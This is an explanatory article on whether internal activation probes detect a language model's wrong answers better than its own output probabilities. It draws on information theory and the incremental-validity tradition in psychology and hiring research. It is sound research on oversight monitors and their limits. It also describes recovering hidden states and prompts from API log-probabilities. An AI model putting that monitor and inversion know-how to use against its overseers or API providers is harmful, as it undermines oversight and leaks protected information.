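# Testing whether internal monitors add information beyond output confidence

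## What does it mean for an internal monitor to add information?

A language model is a program that predicts text. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. It writes by picking a token, appending it to the text and running the computation again. The probabilities are also a rough measure of certainty, which is higher when the model puts 99% on one token than when it spreads its probability over twenty. The model already computes these probabilities to write each answer, so obtaining them requires no extra computation.

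Researchers have also built monitors that work from the model's internal computations, the long lists of numbers it produces on the way to an answer. Many report that such monitors can pick out wrong answers. But an overseer who already has the probabilities needs to know whether the internal monitor improves on them. Medical researchers hold new tests to the same standard. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)* warns that a marker very highly correlated with cheaper routine measures will probably have no clinical value, as a replacement for them or alongside them.

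### From activations to probabilities

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate next-token prediction with the phrase "So long and thanks for". Their example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 as the next word, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Question answering works the same way. Asked who wrote *The Origin of Species*, a good model gives a high probability to "Charles" and then, once "Charles" is in the text, to "Darwin".

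Most large language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector (a list of numbers) for every token position, using the vectors from the layer below. These vectors are the model's activations, also called hidden states. According to the textbook's chapter *Transformers*, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, 16,384 numbers per vector and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. A 50-token prompt therefore produces 6,300 vectors, or roughly 100 million numbers.

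To predict the next token, the model takes just one of those vectors, from the top layer at the last position. It multiplies this vector by a large matrix and gets one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Logits can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that sum to 1:

pᵢ = exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)

Here uᵢ is the logit of token i and pᵢ is its probability. Suppose a multiple-choice question asks who wrote *The Origin of Species* and offers three names. We ignore the rest of the vocabulary.

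| Option | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Charles Darwin | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.665 |
| B. Alfred Russel Wallace | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.245 |
| C. Thomas Huxley | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.090 |

Several measures of certainty follow from the last column. The top-token probability is the largest entry, 0.665. Entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the options, and comes to 0.83 here. It would be 0 if one option had all the probability and 1.10 if the three were equal. Entropy can change even when the top-token probability stays the same. For example, if Wallace and Huxley had equal shares of the remaining 0.335, entropy would rise to 0.87.

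The answer log-probability is the logarithm of the probability of the answer the model wrote. For the single token "A" it is ln 0.665, or −0.41. For a longer answer, researchers add up the tokens' log-probabilities and usually divide by the number of tokens, so that long answers do not look doubtful just because they are long. An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.665 and 0.90 has an average of −0.26, equivalent to a probability of about 0.77 per token.

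Output confidence means any measure of certainty computed from the model's own output probabilities. It does not include verbal confidence, which is the certainty a model states in words or numbers when asked. Output confidence is a strong baseline for any internal monitor. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that confidence derived from output probabilities correlates strongly with accuracy, and it takes a single run of the model, whereas other methods need many sampled answers.

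A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. Among answers given with probability 0.665, about two thirds should be correct. If only 50 out of 100 were, the gap would be 0.165. The usual summary, expected calibration error, groups answers into bins by confidence and averages the gaps across bins, weighted by the number of answers in each. Confidence can still help find errors when calibration is poor. A model could overstate every probability and still give its wrong answers lower probabilities than its right ones. An overseer could then use past results to correct the probabilities without looking inside the model.

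### Probes, and how to score them

The commonest internal monitor is an activation probe, a small classifier that predicts a label from the model's activations. A linear probe for wrong answers usually takes the logistic form:

P(wrong) = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The vector h is the activation at one chosen layer and token position. The probe multiplies each number in h by the corresponding weight in w, adds the results and a constant b, and uses σ to convert the total to a value between 0 and 1. For example, a total of −1.4 becomes a 20% chance of error. To train the probe, researchers label answers right or wrong, record the activations behind each answer, and adjust w and b until the output is high for the wrong answers and low for the right ones. Training doesn't change the language model. The researchers then test the probe on answers that weren't used in training. On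 Llama 3.1 405B, a probe at one layer would have 16,385 adjustable numbers, compared with 405 billion in the model.

Studies differ in where they read the activations. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) searches over layers and the last few positions of the prompt, so its probes run before the model has written anything. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) fixes the layer in advance at 70% of the model's depth and, on multiple-choice questions, reads the activations at the position of the answer letter.

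Li and colleagues also use a common classification of monitors by what they can access. A black-box monitor uses only text, a grey-box monitor can also use output probabilities, and a white-box monitor, such as a probe, has access to activations.

Most studies compare monitors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a monitor scores a random positive case, here a wrong answer, above a random negative one, here a right answer. Suppose a probe gives two wrong answers scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three right answers scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There are six pairs of a wrong and a right answer, and the probe scores the wrong answer higher in five of them, so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Only the order of the scores matters, so AUROC does not measure calibration. It also averages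 over every alarm threshold, including many that no overseer would use.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

A study of a probe can show that the probe predicts errors by itself, that it predicts them better than output confidence does, or that the two together predict them better than output confidence alone.

It is easiest to show that a monitor predicts errors by itself. *LLM Microscope* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) trained classifiers on activations from the first token of each answer and predicted whether the answer was correct with about 75% accuracy. But a rule that ignores the activations can also score well. On trivia questions put to Llama 3 8B, always guessing the more common outcome was right 69.9% of the time, and the classifier was right 75.9% of the time. Asking the model to rate its finished answer reached 78.9%, although the classifier beat these ratings on the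 other five models. None of these comparisons includes output confidence.

The result also depends heavily on the criterion, the outcome the monitor is meant to predict. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) planted mistakes in the early steps of arithmetic problems and trained probes to detect them. The probes' AUROC exceeded 0.98 on all five model variants tested, but they were close to chance at predicting whether a mistake would lead to a wrong final answer.

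Outperforming output confidence is harder. *Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) compared probes with output confidence on 500 trivia questions and seven models, none larger than 7 billion parameters. Output confidence had the higher AUROC on five of the seven models, including Pythia-6.9B, where it scored 0.761 and the probe scored 0.660. The probe scored higher only on the two smallest models, by 0.032 and 0.008.

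The probes in those five models may still have been useful to someone who already had the probabilities. A probe can be wrong more often than confidence and still be right about some cases that confidence gets wrong. Testing for this requires combining the two, because comparing their accuracy doesn't show which cases each gets right. Of the three claims, only the one about combining them answers whether the probe adds information.

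Li and colleagues set up such a test. They first built an output-side baseline, a predictor fitted to everything available without activations: the answer, its format, its text, the token probabilities, the agreement among repeated samples, and the prompt. They then built a fused model by adding the probe's score to that baseline. The difference on the same held-out answers is the conditional gain:

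Conditional gain = AUROC(baseline + probe) − AUROC(baseline)

In one task, the model read a description of a hacking technique or software weakness and had to give its official identifier. An answer counted as wrong if it contained an identifier that did not exist. In the other task, the model answered multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity. The results for the model Qwen2.5-7B were as follows.

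| Task | Baseline | Probe alone | Fused model | Conditional gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling identifiers | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 |
| Multiple choice | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 |

On identifiers, the probe did clearly worse than the baseline, but the fused model still improved on the baseline, with a 95% confidence interval for the gain that excluded zero. So a probe can add information to a baseline without beating it. The gain was tiny, though, with the fused model correctly ordering only 16 more out of every 10,000 pairs of a wrong and a right answer. On multiple choice, where the probe's AUROC was much lower than on identifiers, the fused model correctly ordered 289 more. A high AUROC for a probe alone is therefore weak evidence of how much it will add.

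If a probe ranks answers better than the baseline does, it adds information to that baseline, because a model that combines the two could use the probe alone and outperform the baseline. But a probe that beats top-token probability may still add nothing to a predictor that uses both that probability and the text of the answer.

### A worked example with 100 answers

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and an overseer has time to check only 20, so each monitor may flag 20. Output confidence flags the 20 least certain answers and catches 12 errors. Probe A flags the same 20 answers. Probe B catches only 9 errors, but 5 of them are errors that output confidence missed.

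| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors that confidence missed | Right answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output confidence | 12 | – | 8 |
| Probe A | 12 | 0 | 8 |
| Probe B | 9 | 5 | 11 |

Probe A catches more errors than probe B, 12 to 9, but B is more useful to an overseer who already uses confidence. At this threshold, A catches no errors that confidence misses, while B catches five.

How much more useful B is depends on how the overseer combines the lists. Checking every answer that either confidence or B flags would catch 17 errors, but it would require checking between 28 and 36 answers, and confidence alone would probably catch more than 12 errors if it could flag that many answers. A fair comparison keeps the number of answers checked at 20. Suppose 10 of the 12 errors caught by confidence are among its 12 strongest flags. The overseer could keep those 12 flags and use the other eight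 checks on B's strongest flags among the remaining answers. If these include the five new errors, the overseer catches 15 errors instead of 12. Most of that gain disappears if the new errors are far down B's list.

Some of B's new catches could also be luck. Flagging 20 answers at random would catch, on average, 1.6 of the eight errors that confidence missed. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) measures exclusive catch, the share of all errors that one monitor flags and another misses when both flag the same number of cases. Probe B's exclusive catch is 5 out of 20, or 25%, against 8% for random flags. The paper's real figures are much closer together. With a fifth of all tokens flagged, a probe on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, had an exclusive catch of 14.9%, and a random ranking would have had 13.0%, so chance could account for most of the probe's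 apparent new coverage.

### Errors made with high confidence

The eight errors that confidence missed in the example were wrong answers to which the model assigned relatively high probabilities. Overseers most need another source of warning for these errors. Low-confidence answers already get checked, or the system can decline to give them, but a filter based on confidence lets through a wrong answer with a probability of 0.95.

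Such answers are common in models further trained to follow instructions. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, put 22,267 factual questions to five pairs of models. Each pair had a base model, trained only to predict text, and its instruction-tuned version. The tuned versions gave 10 to 35 times as many wrong answers with an average token probability of at least 0.95. The base version of Qwen3-8B gave 1,935 answers at that level of confidence, and 50 of them (2.6%) were wrong. The tuned version gave 6,908, and 1,768 (26%) were wrong. Sampling the model again often fails to expose these errors, since tuned models repeated the same false answer for 68.4% of their confident errors.

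Newer models have the problem too, at least on some tasks. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested models on spotting false statements in other models' text. For two GPT-6 models, errors were most frequent in the highest confidence bin, much as correct decisions were. The problem varies in severity between models, since only 10% of errors by another model, clef, came with confidence of 0.9 or more.

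Even so, activations may not contain the missing warning. Huang and colleagues also applied the final unembedding step (the matrix that produces logits) to the activations of earlier layers in Mistral-7B, one of their models. Confident errors and confident correct answers followed nearly the same course through the middle layers, and the researchers found no early warning sign. Their method reads each layer's activations as a prediction of the next token, so a probe trained directly on right and wrong answers might still separate the two groups.

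## What can activations hold that output probabilities lack?

A model computes its output probabilities from its activations, so the probabilities can't contain information about an error that the activations lack. Information theory states this as the data-processing inequality. Let Y be the criterion, here whether an answer is wrong. Let X be some data, and let t(X) be the result of any fixed computation on X. Then

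I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I is mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable from learning the other. If X is the vector from the top layer and t is the computation that turns it into probabilities, the vector is at least as informative about errors as the probabilities are.

The inequality does little to support activation probes. Its two sides can be equal, and for the top-layer vector they nearly are. It also applies one step earlier, where the model computes its activations from text, and there it implies that the text holds at least as much information as the activations.

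### Recovering activations from probabilities

Most models normalise the top-layer vector, rescaling it to a standard length, before they compute logits. The result is h, a list of d numbers. The unembedding matrix W has one row for each of the V tokens in the vocabulary, and the logits are u = Wh. V is usually much larger than d. In Llama 3.1 405B, W gives about 128,000 equations for 16,384 unknowns, so someone who has W and all the logits can normally solve for h. This requires W to have rank d, which means that any change to h changes at least one logit. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, assumed full rank and used this structure to estimate, from outputs alone, that the vectors in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo have 4,096 numbers.

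Companies that sell access to a model usually return log-probabilities instead of logits. Log-probabilities are the logits minus a constant shared by all tokens, so the differences between tokens are unchanged. Without that constant, the rank condition is slightly stricter, because no change to h may shift all the logits by the same amount.

The three options in the question about *The Origin of Species* have logits of 2, 1 and 0 and log-probabilities of −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. If h has two numbers and the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), subtracting the last log-probability from the other two gives 2 and 1, which is h. If the rows are instead (1, 0), (0.5, 0) and (0, 0), an h of (2, 7) and an h of (2, −3) both produce logits of 2, 1 and 0. The second number affects no logit, so nobody could recover it from the output.

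Real models seem to be close to the first case. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) show that d + 1 log-probabilities are enough to recover h up to a linear transformation, as long as the chosen tokens' rows meet the rank condition. GPT-3.5 Turbo requires around 4,600 of the 100,277 available log-probabilities. In practice they used about 100 extra tokens, picked at random, because some rows were almost linear combinations of others.

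The output probabilities lose the length that the top-layer vector had before normalisation. In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025), mapping a model's log-probabilities back through W gives a point on a sphere, so only the direction of the original vector remains.

A linear probe on h is therefore also a linear function of the log-probabilities, with different weights. If such a probe outperforms top-token probability, this shows only that the top token's probability is a poor summary of the output, which may still contain the information.

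### What a single number leaves out

Output confidence is usually one number computed from many thousands of logits, and most of the information loss occurs in this step. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) measured the loss in *What do your logits know?*, using models that read images as well as text. They showed each model a scene of simple objects and asked for a one-word answer on whether it contained a certain object. They then trained linear probes to predict properties of the scene from the model's activations and from different amounts of its output. The table gives two of the results for Qwen3-VL-8B.

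| Available to the probe | Accuracy on the object's colour | Average error in counting the other objects |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.12 | 2.00 |
| The "Yes" and "No" logits | 0.14 | 1.78 |
| The 20 highest logits for each question | 0.48 | 1.55 |
| 30 to 40 logits | 0.84 | 1.51 |
| Roughly 500 to 600 logits | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Activations at the best layer | 0.85 | 0.60 |

The two logits behind the answer contained almost no information about the object's colour, while a few dozen logits predicted it about as well as the activations did. The third row matters because several commercial APIs return only the top 20.

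Colour has little to do with whether an answer is wrong, so the study is only indirect evidence about errors. But the researchers also added noise to the images, which did change the answers. Predicting the amount of noise from the "Yes" and "No" logits gave a mean squared error of 0.78, compared with 0.01 from the activations and 1.00 from a constant guess. The two logits, which an overseer would look at first, therefore lacked most of the information about the noise, even though the noise affected the answers.

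A probe can also use activations from any layer or token position, whereas each next-token distribution is computed from a single final-layer vector. A warning sign might be easy to detect in a middle layer but hard to detect in the final one.

### The text already determines the activations

Strictly speaking, though, the top-layer vector has not lost that information either. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that in standard transformers, two different prompts almost surely give different vectors at the last position. The vector therefore identifies the whole prompt, and the prompt determines every other activation. The proof assumes smooth components and random starting weights, and the result could fail if the numbers are deliberately rounded. But in billions of comparisons on six models, the researchers found no two prompts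 with the same vector.

Recovering the prompt can still be hard. Their algorithm takes each position in order and tries candidate tokens until one reproduces the observed activations. This requires the activations at every position, and they leave efficient recovery from the last position's vector alone to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) says that there is a single correct answer and "the difficulty lies in computing it efficiently". Nazir and colleagues trained a model to guess hidden prompts from log-probabilities. It recovered 24% of prompts to Llama 2 Chat word for word from one next-token distribution, and 51% from 64 successive ones.

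The same reasoning applies to activations. A model's weights are fixed across questions, so its activations depend only on the text, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power could recompute them from the prompt and answer. By the data-processing inequality, activations therefore have no more mutual information with errors than the text does, and combining them with the text adds none. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) report in *Conditional probing* that Pimentel and colleagues had concluded from this argument that probing is not meaningful.

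Hewitt and colleagues concluded instead that mutual information is the wrong measure, because it assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. Actual monitors are small classifiers, other language models or people with a few minutes per case, and for them it matters a great deal whether the computation has already been done.

### Usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point with encryption. An encrypted message and its plain text have the same mutual information with the message's topic, because unlimited computation can turn one into the other. But a person can name the topic only from the plain text, so decryption adds information the person can use without adding mutual information.

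To measure this, choose a family 𝒱 of predictors, for example all logistic regressions. Each predictor f takes an input x and gives a probability f[x](y) to each possible outcome y. The uncertainty that remains is the smallest average penalty any member of the family can achieve:

H_𝒱(Y | X) = min over f in 𝒱 of the average of −log f[x](y)

Usable information is the reduction in that uncertainty from having X:

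I_𝒱(X → Y) = H_𝒱(Y) − H_𝒱(Y | X)

If 𝒱 contains every possible function, usable information is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family, the data-processing inequality no longer holds, and computation can make information usable. For example, a transformer's layers can turn text into vectors from which a logistic regression can predict errors. They can also make information less usable. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a representation may have high mutual information with an outcome but low usable information if it encodes the outcome in a highly nonlinear form.

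For an overseer who already has a baseline B, such as output confidence, the relevant quantity is what activations A add to it. Hewitt and colleagues define conditional usable information as

I_𝒱(A → Y | B) = H_𝒱(Y | B) − H_𝒱(Y | B, A)

Researchers use conditional probing to estimate how much information activations add to a baseline. They train one predictor on the baseline alone and another on the baseline and the activations. The estimate is how much lower the second predictor's log loss is on held-out data, where log loss is the average of −log of the probability given to the actual outcome. The true value cannot be negative, since a predictor can give the activations zero weight, but the estimate can be negative if the larger predictor overfits.

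Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 200 of them wrong, and both confidence and the probe have just two levels.

| Confidence | Probe | Answers | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Alarm | 100 | 45 |
| High | No alarm | 700 | 35 |
| Low | Alarm | 100 | 60 |
| Low | No alarm | 100 | 60 |

For simplicity, this example assumes that the same proportions hold on new answers. A predictor that uses only the overall error rate of 20% has a log loss of 0.722 bits per answer. One that uses the confidence level predicts an error rate of 10% or 60%, and its loss is 0.569 bits. Adding whether the probe raised an alarm lowers the loss to 0.494 bits. The probe's conditional usable information is therefore 0.569 − 0.494, or 0.075 bits per answer, about half of the 0.153 bits that confidence provided.

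The probe alone has a log loss of 0.620, so it provides 0.102 bits. Subtracting the 0.153 bits for confidence gives −0.051, a negative score even though the probe adds useful information. Hewitt and colleagues call this subtraction baselined probing and show that it can mislead in practice. In ELMo, an older language model, baselined probing gave 0.20 bits of information about parts of speech in the lower of two layers and 0.16 in the upper one. When they instead conditioned on the model's initial word vectors, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20. About half of the apparent decline between the layers was in information that the word vectors already supplied.

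The measured gain also depends on the family of predictors. In the example, the probe helps only when confidence is high. A logistic regression that adds one fixed weight for an alarm cannot limit the alarm's effect to those cases, so its log loss falls only to 0.529, a gain of 0.040 bits instead of 0.075 for the same probe and answers. Reports of a gain should therefore state the kind of predictor used, and a richer predictor fitted to the baseline alone might remove the gain.

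The cybersecurity tests described earlier use the same design to measure conditional gain, but compare AUROC instead of log loss. Unlike AUROC, log loss can improve when the probabilities become more accurate but their ranking stays the same.

### Where a gain could come from

Some information in a model's activations may leave no trace in the output that a simple monitor can read. Fedzechkina and colleagues used probes to predict four properties of the background objects. For two of them, the probe scored 0.51 and 0.50 with 500 to 600 logits, where chance is 0.50, and 0.67 and 0.65 with activations. If signs of an error were also readable only from activations, an overseer would need access to them to detect the error.

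Other information, such as the object's colour, reaches the output but is spread over many logits. A probe may then outperform top-token probability but not a classifier fitted to a few dozen logits. There are signs of this in error prediction too. When Carmichael added entropy to the controls for a probe on GPT-2, the probe's remaining correlation with the model's prediction errors fell from 0.289 to 0.211. However, a mid-layer signal can also survive a control trained on the final layer. A gain of this kind may not justify a probe for a developer who has all the logits and can fit a logit classifier instead, but an outside auditor who sees only 20 logits cannot fit that classifier.

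A probe can also be useful because it can run on the prompt's activations, before the model has generated an answer whose log-probability can be measured. The finished answer's probabilities may contain the same information, so an overseer who can wait for the answer might gain nothing from the probe.

Finally, the model produces new activations as it processes the tokens after the answer, and each of these can draw on the complete answer. The argument about recovering h from the logits does not apply to these later activations, because the answer's probabilities don't depend on them.

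### Confidence before and after a decision

Decision neuroscience offers a reason to expect new information at that stage. *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017) compares models of how people judge their own choices. For example, a person might have to decide whether a cloud of dots is moving left (d = −1) or right (d = 1). The brain receives a noisy signal X, drawn from a normal distribution with mean d and variance σ², and the person answers "right" if X is above zero.

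In a first-order model, the same signal determines both the choice and the confidence in it. If both directions are equally likely beforehand, the probability of "right" is

P(d = 1 | X) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2X/σ²))

With σ = 1 and X = 0.5, the person answers "right" with 73% confidence. Confidence can never fall below 50%, because any signal that made "left" more likely would also have made the person answer "left". A purely first-order system can therefore be unsure of its answer, but it can never rate the answer as more likely wrong than right.

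People notice their mistakes, often immediately. One explanation is that evidence keeps arriving after they choose. If a second, independent signal of −1.5 follows the first signal of 0.5, the total is −1, and the probability that the choice "right" was correct drops to 12%. Fleming and Daw call this a postdecisional model.

Their second-order model is more general. Confidence comes from a separate signal, X_conf, which is correlated with the signal behind the choice but not identical to it. The person combines X_conf with the action a that they took:

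P(d | X_conf, a) ∝ P(d | X_conf) × P(a | X_conf, d)

A person's action is itself evidence about the correct answer if they are usually right. In one simulation, confidence was about 70% even when the confidence signal, X_conf, favoured neither direction. The model detects errors best when X_conf is precise and only weakly correlated with the signal behind the choice. If the two signals are perfectly correlated and equally noisy, the model reduces to the first-order model.

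Human experiments support the idea that processing continues after a choice. Murphy, Robertson and colleagues (2015), in *Neural evidence accumulation persists after choice to inform metacognitive judgments*, found that the brain signal that triggers a decision keeps developing afterwards and determines when, and how accurately, people report errors. Siedlecka, Koculak and Paulewicz (2021), in *Confidence in action*, tested 54 volunteers and found that confidence ratings tracked accuracy more closely when people gave them after responding. But these were simple perceptual tasks. Yeung and Summerfield (2012), in *Metacognition in human decision-making*, also conclude that confidence and error detection rely on processing after the decision, but criticise the field for focusing narrowly on simple, discrete decisions.

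Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, apply the framework to language models. They treat the log-probabilities of the answer as the first-order signal. If the model always writes its most probable token, those probabilities cannot favour a different one. Later activations could act as the second-order signal, and the experiments found a signal just after the answer that predicts whether the model will judge that answer correct. The researchers compare the two signals to recall and recognition, since a person may fail to remember a name and still recognise that a suggested name is wrong.

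The analogy is loose because the chosen option in a two-way choice always has a probability of at least 50%, while an open question has many possible answers and the best one can fall below 50%. If the model's best answer has a probability of 30% and its probabilities are well calibrated, output confidence already implies that the answer is probably wrong. A second-order signal would therefore be most valuable when the model is confident but wrong.

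Unlike the person watching the dots, a language model also normally receives no new evidence about the question after answering. Its later activations are computed from the same weights and text, so they add no mutual information to what the text already contains. They can still add usable information, because checking a finished answer against the question is a different computation from producing it. But if the model is asked whether its answer is right, the result of that check could also appear in its output, as the probabilities of "yes" and "no". A probe on the later activations therefore has to improve on those probabilities too.

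## How do psychologists show that a new test earns its place?

In the 1950s, psychologists began to ask whether a new test improves on what its users already know. An employer has application forms and references before any test, and a clinician has the patient's history. Hunsley and Meyer (2003), in *The Incremental Validity of Psychological Testing and Assessment*, trace the idea to work such as Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser's 1957 book on tests and hiring decisions. By then, some specialists wanted any new hiring test to predict better than the best methods already in use. In 1959, Paul Meehl added that the better prediction should lead to better help for the person tested.

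Lee Sechrest set out the idea of incremental validity in 1963. He argued that a test should both beat chance and improve on easily obtained information, such as a brief case history, basic biographical facts and a short interview, and preferably on simpler and cheaper tests too. Clinical researchers were slow to follow this advice. Howard Garb's 1984 review of their work found only 32 qualifying studies, and many common tests had never undergone such a comparison. Personnel psychologists took the idea furthest, which Hunsley and Meyer attribute to clear outcomes, such as job success, and to the money employers stand to gain from predicting them.

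### The rise in R-squared

Psychologists usually use hierarchical regression. A regression finds the weights that best predict a criterion from one or more measures, and R² is the share of the criterion's variance that its predictions account for. Researchers fit one regression with the existing measures, then another with the new measure added. The rise in R², written ΔR², is the new measure's incremental validity. Conditional gain and conditional probing follow the same two steps but score the predictions by AUROC and log loss, which suit a yes-or-no criterion such as whether an answer is wrong.

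With two tests, three correlations determine the result. Let r₁ and r₂ be the tests' validities, meaning their correlations with the criterion, and let r₁₂ be the correlation between the tests. Then

R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2r₁r₂r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

The first test alone has an R² of r₁². Subtracting this leaves

ΔR² = (r₂ − r₁r₁₂)² / (1 − r₁₂²)

The product r₁r₁₂ is the validity the second test would have if it predicted the criterion only through its overlap with the first. The second test improves the prediction only if its actual validity differs from that product. In the table below, the first test always has a validity of 0.5, so its R² is 0.25.

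| Validity of second test | Correlation between tests | r₂ − r₁r₁₂ | ΔR² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.094 |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| 0.0 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.083 |

The first three rows describe equally valid tests, but the first adds nearly twenty times as much as the second, and the third adds nothing. Hunsley and Meyer suggest that a third measure makes a reasonable contribution if its semipartial correlation, the square root of its ΔR², is 0.15 to 0.20, which is equivalent to a ΔR² of about 0.02 to 0.04.

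The last row is an example of suppression. The second test has no correlation with the criterion, yet adding it raises R² from 0.25 to 0.333. Suppose the first test is a written exam for mechanics, and scores depend partly on reading speed, which makes no difference to repairing engines. A reading test cannot predict who will be a good mechanic, but it can help show whose exam score is too high or too low because of reading speed. The regression gives the exam a weight of 0.67 and the reading test a weight of −0.33, and the negative weight corrects for reading speed.

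Output confidence may need the same kind of correction. An answer's log-probability tends to be lower when the answer can be worded in many ways, whether or not it is right. A probe that detected only the number of possible wordings could have an AUROC of 0.5 for errors and still improve a monitor based on log-probability, so researchers who discard every probe that fails by itself would miss it. But this improvement would not show that the activations contain separate information about errors. Summing the probabilities of the different wordings might work as well without a probe.

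How much a test adds also depends on the order in which researchers enter the measures. In an example from Hunsley and Meyer, test A accounts for 15% of the variance in the criterion, test B for 20%, and the two together for 24%. B adds 9 points if A is entered first, but A adds only 4 if B is entered first. The tests share 11 points of predictive variance, which count toward whichever test is entered first. More than half of what B predicts (11 of its 20 points) is therefore available from A, which may be a reason not to buy B if it is expensive.

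### Hiring: what adds to an ability test?

Schmidt and Hunter (1998), in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, summarised 85 years of research on predicting job performance. They calculated how much each of 18 other methods would add to a test of general cognitive ability, and reported the gains in R, the square root of R². The table gives some of their results, along with revised validities that Paul Sackett and colleagues published in 2022. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) discuss the revisions further in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*.

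| Method | Validity (1998) | Correlation with ability | Gain in R over ability | Validity (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability test | 0.51 | – | – | 0.31 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| Integrity test | 0.41 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
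| Assessment centre | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| Biographical data | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.38 |
| Reference checks | 0.26 | 0 (assumed) | 0.06 | – |

Integrity tests, which employers use to screen out people likely to steal or drink on the job, added more than work samples despite lower validity, because their scores had no correlation with ability. Assessment centres, where candidates complete a series of exercises, added very little. In one set of 106 centres, 74% already included a written intelligence test. Reference checks seem to add more than biographical data, but Schmidt and Hunter had no data on how references correlate with ability and assumed the correlation was zero. Any positive correlation would make the gain smaller.

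The 2022 revision lowered most of the validities, mainly because of range restriction. Employers learn how well people perform only if they hire them. If they hire on test scores, employees' scores vary less than applicants' did, so the correlation between scores and performance is lower among employees than it would be among all applicants. Researchers therefore adjust the correlation upwards, and the adjustment is larger when employees' scores vary much less than applicants'. Under the standard formula for direct selection on a test, an observed correlation of 0.30 becomes 0.41 if employees' scores vary 70% as much as applicants', but only 0.33 if they vary 90% as much.

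Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier researchers had used the wrong ratio for most studies. The ratios came from predictive studies, in which researchers test applicants and measure their performance later. But about 80% of the studies were concurrent, in which researchers test current employees, and these employees had rarely been hired based on that test. In simulations, Sackett's team found that scores in such groups usually vary at least 90% as much as among applicants. They concluded that researchers without good evidence on the ratio should make no correction.

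In *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023) call this a sweeping recommendation without compelling evidence. They point out that the average ratio for ability tests is around 0.70, and that older reviews found about the same observed validities in predictive and concurrent studies. *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability* (Kulikowski, 2023) adds that employers select on ability even without a test, because education and interview performance both depend on it. Sackett and colleagues accept that restriction can matter in concurrent studies, but only if the original basis for hiring correlated above 0.70 with the test and the employer took 10% of applicants or fewer, a combination they consider implausible as an average. *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates* (Steel and Fariborzi, 2024) traces overcorrection to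 a different practice, using national norms instead of the spread among recent local applicants.

Newer data make the dispute less important for the ability test. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship* pools 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people, and reports an average validity of 0.16 before corrections and 0.22 after. Even if employees' scores varied only 70% as much as applicants' in every sample, the corrected figure would be roughly 0.3, well below 0.51.

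The revision also lowered the estimate of how much the ability test adds. Sackett and colleagues combined it with five other methods and then removed it. R fell from 0.66 to 0.46 with the older validities, but only from 0.61 to 0.56 with the revised ones, so the test's estimated contribution was a quarter of what it had been. The order in which methods are added also matters more with the revised validities. In 1998 ability tests and structured interviews had equal validities, and each added 0.12 to the other. With the 2022 validities and the same correlation of 0.30 between the two, the interview adds 0.15 to the ability test, but the ability test adds only 0.04 to the interview.

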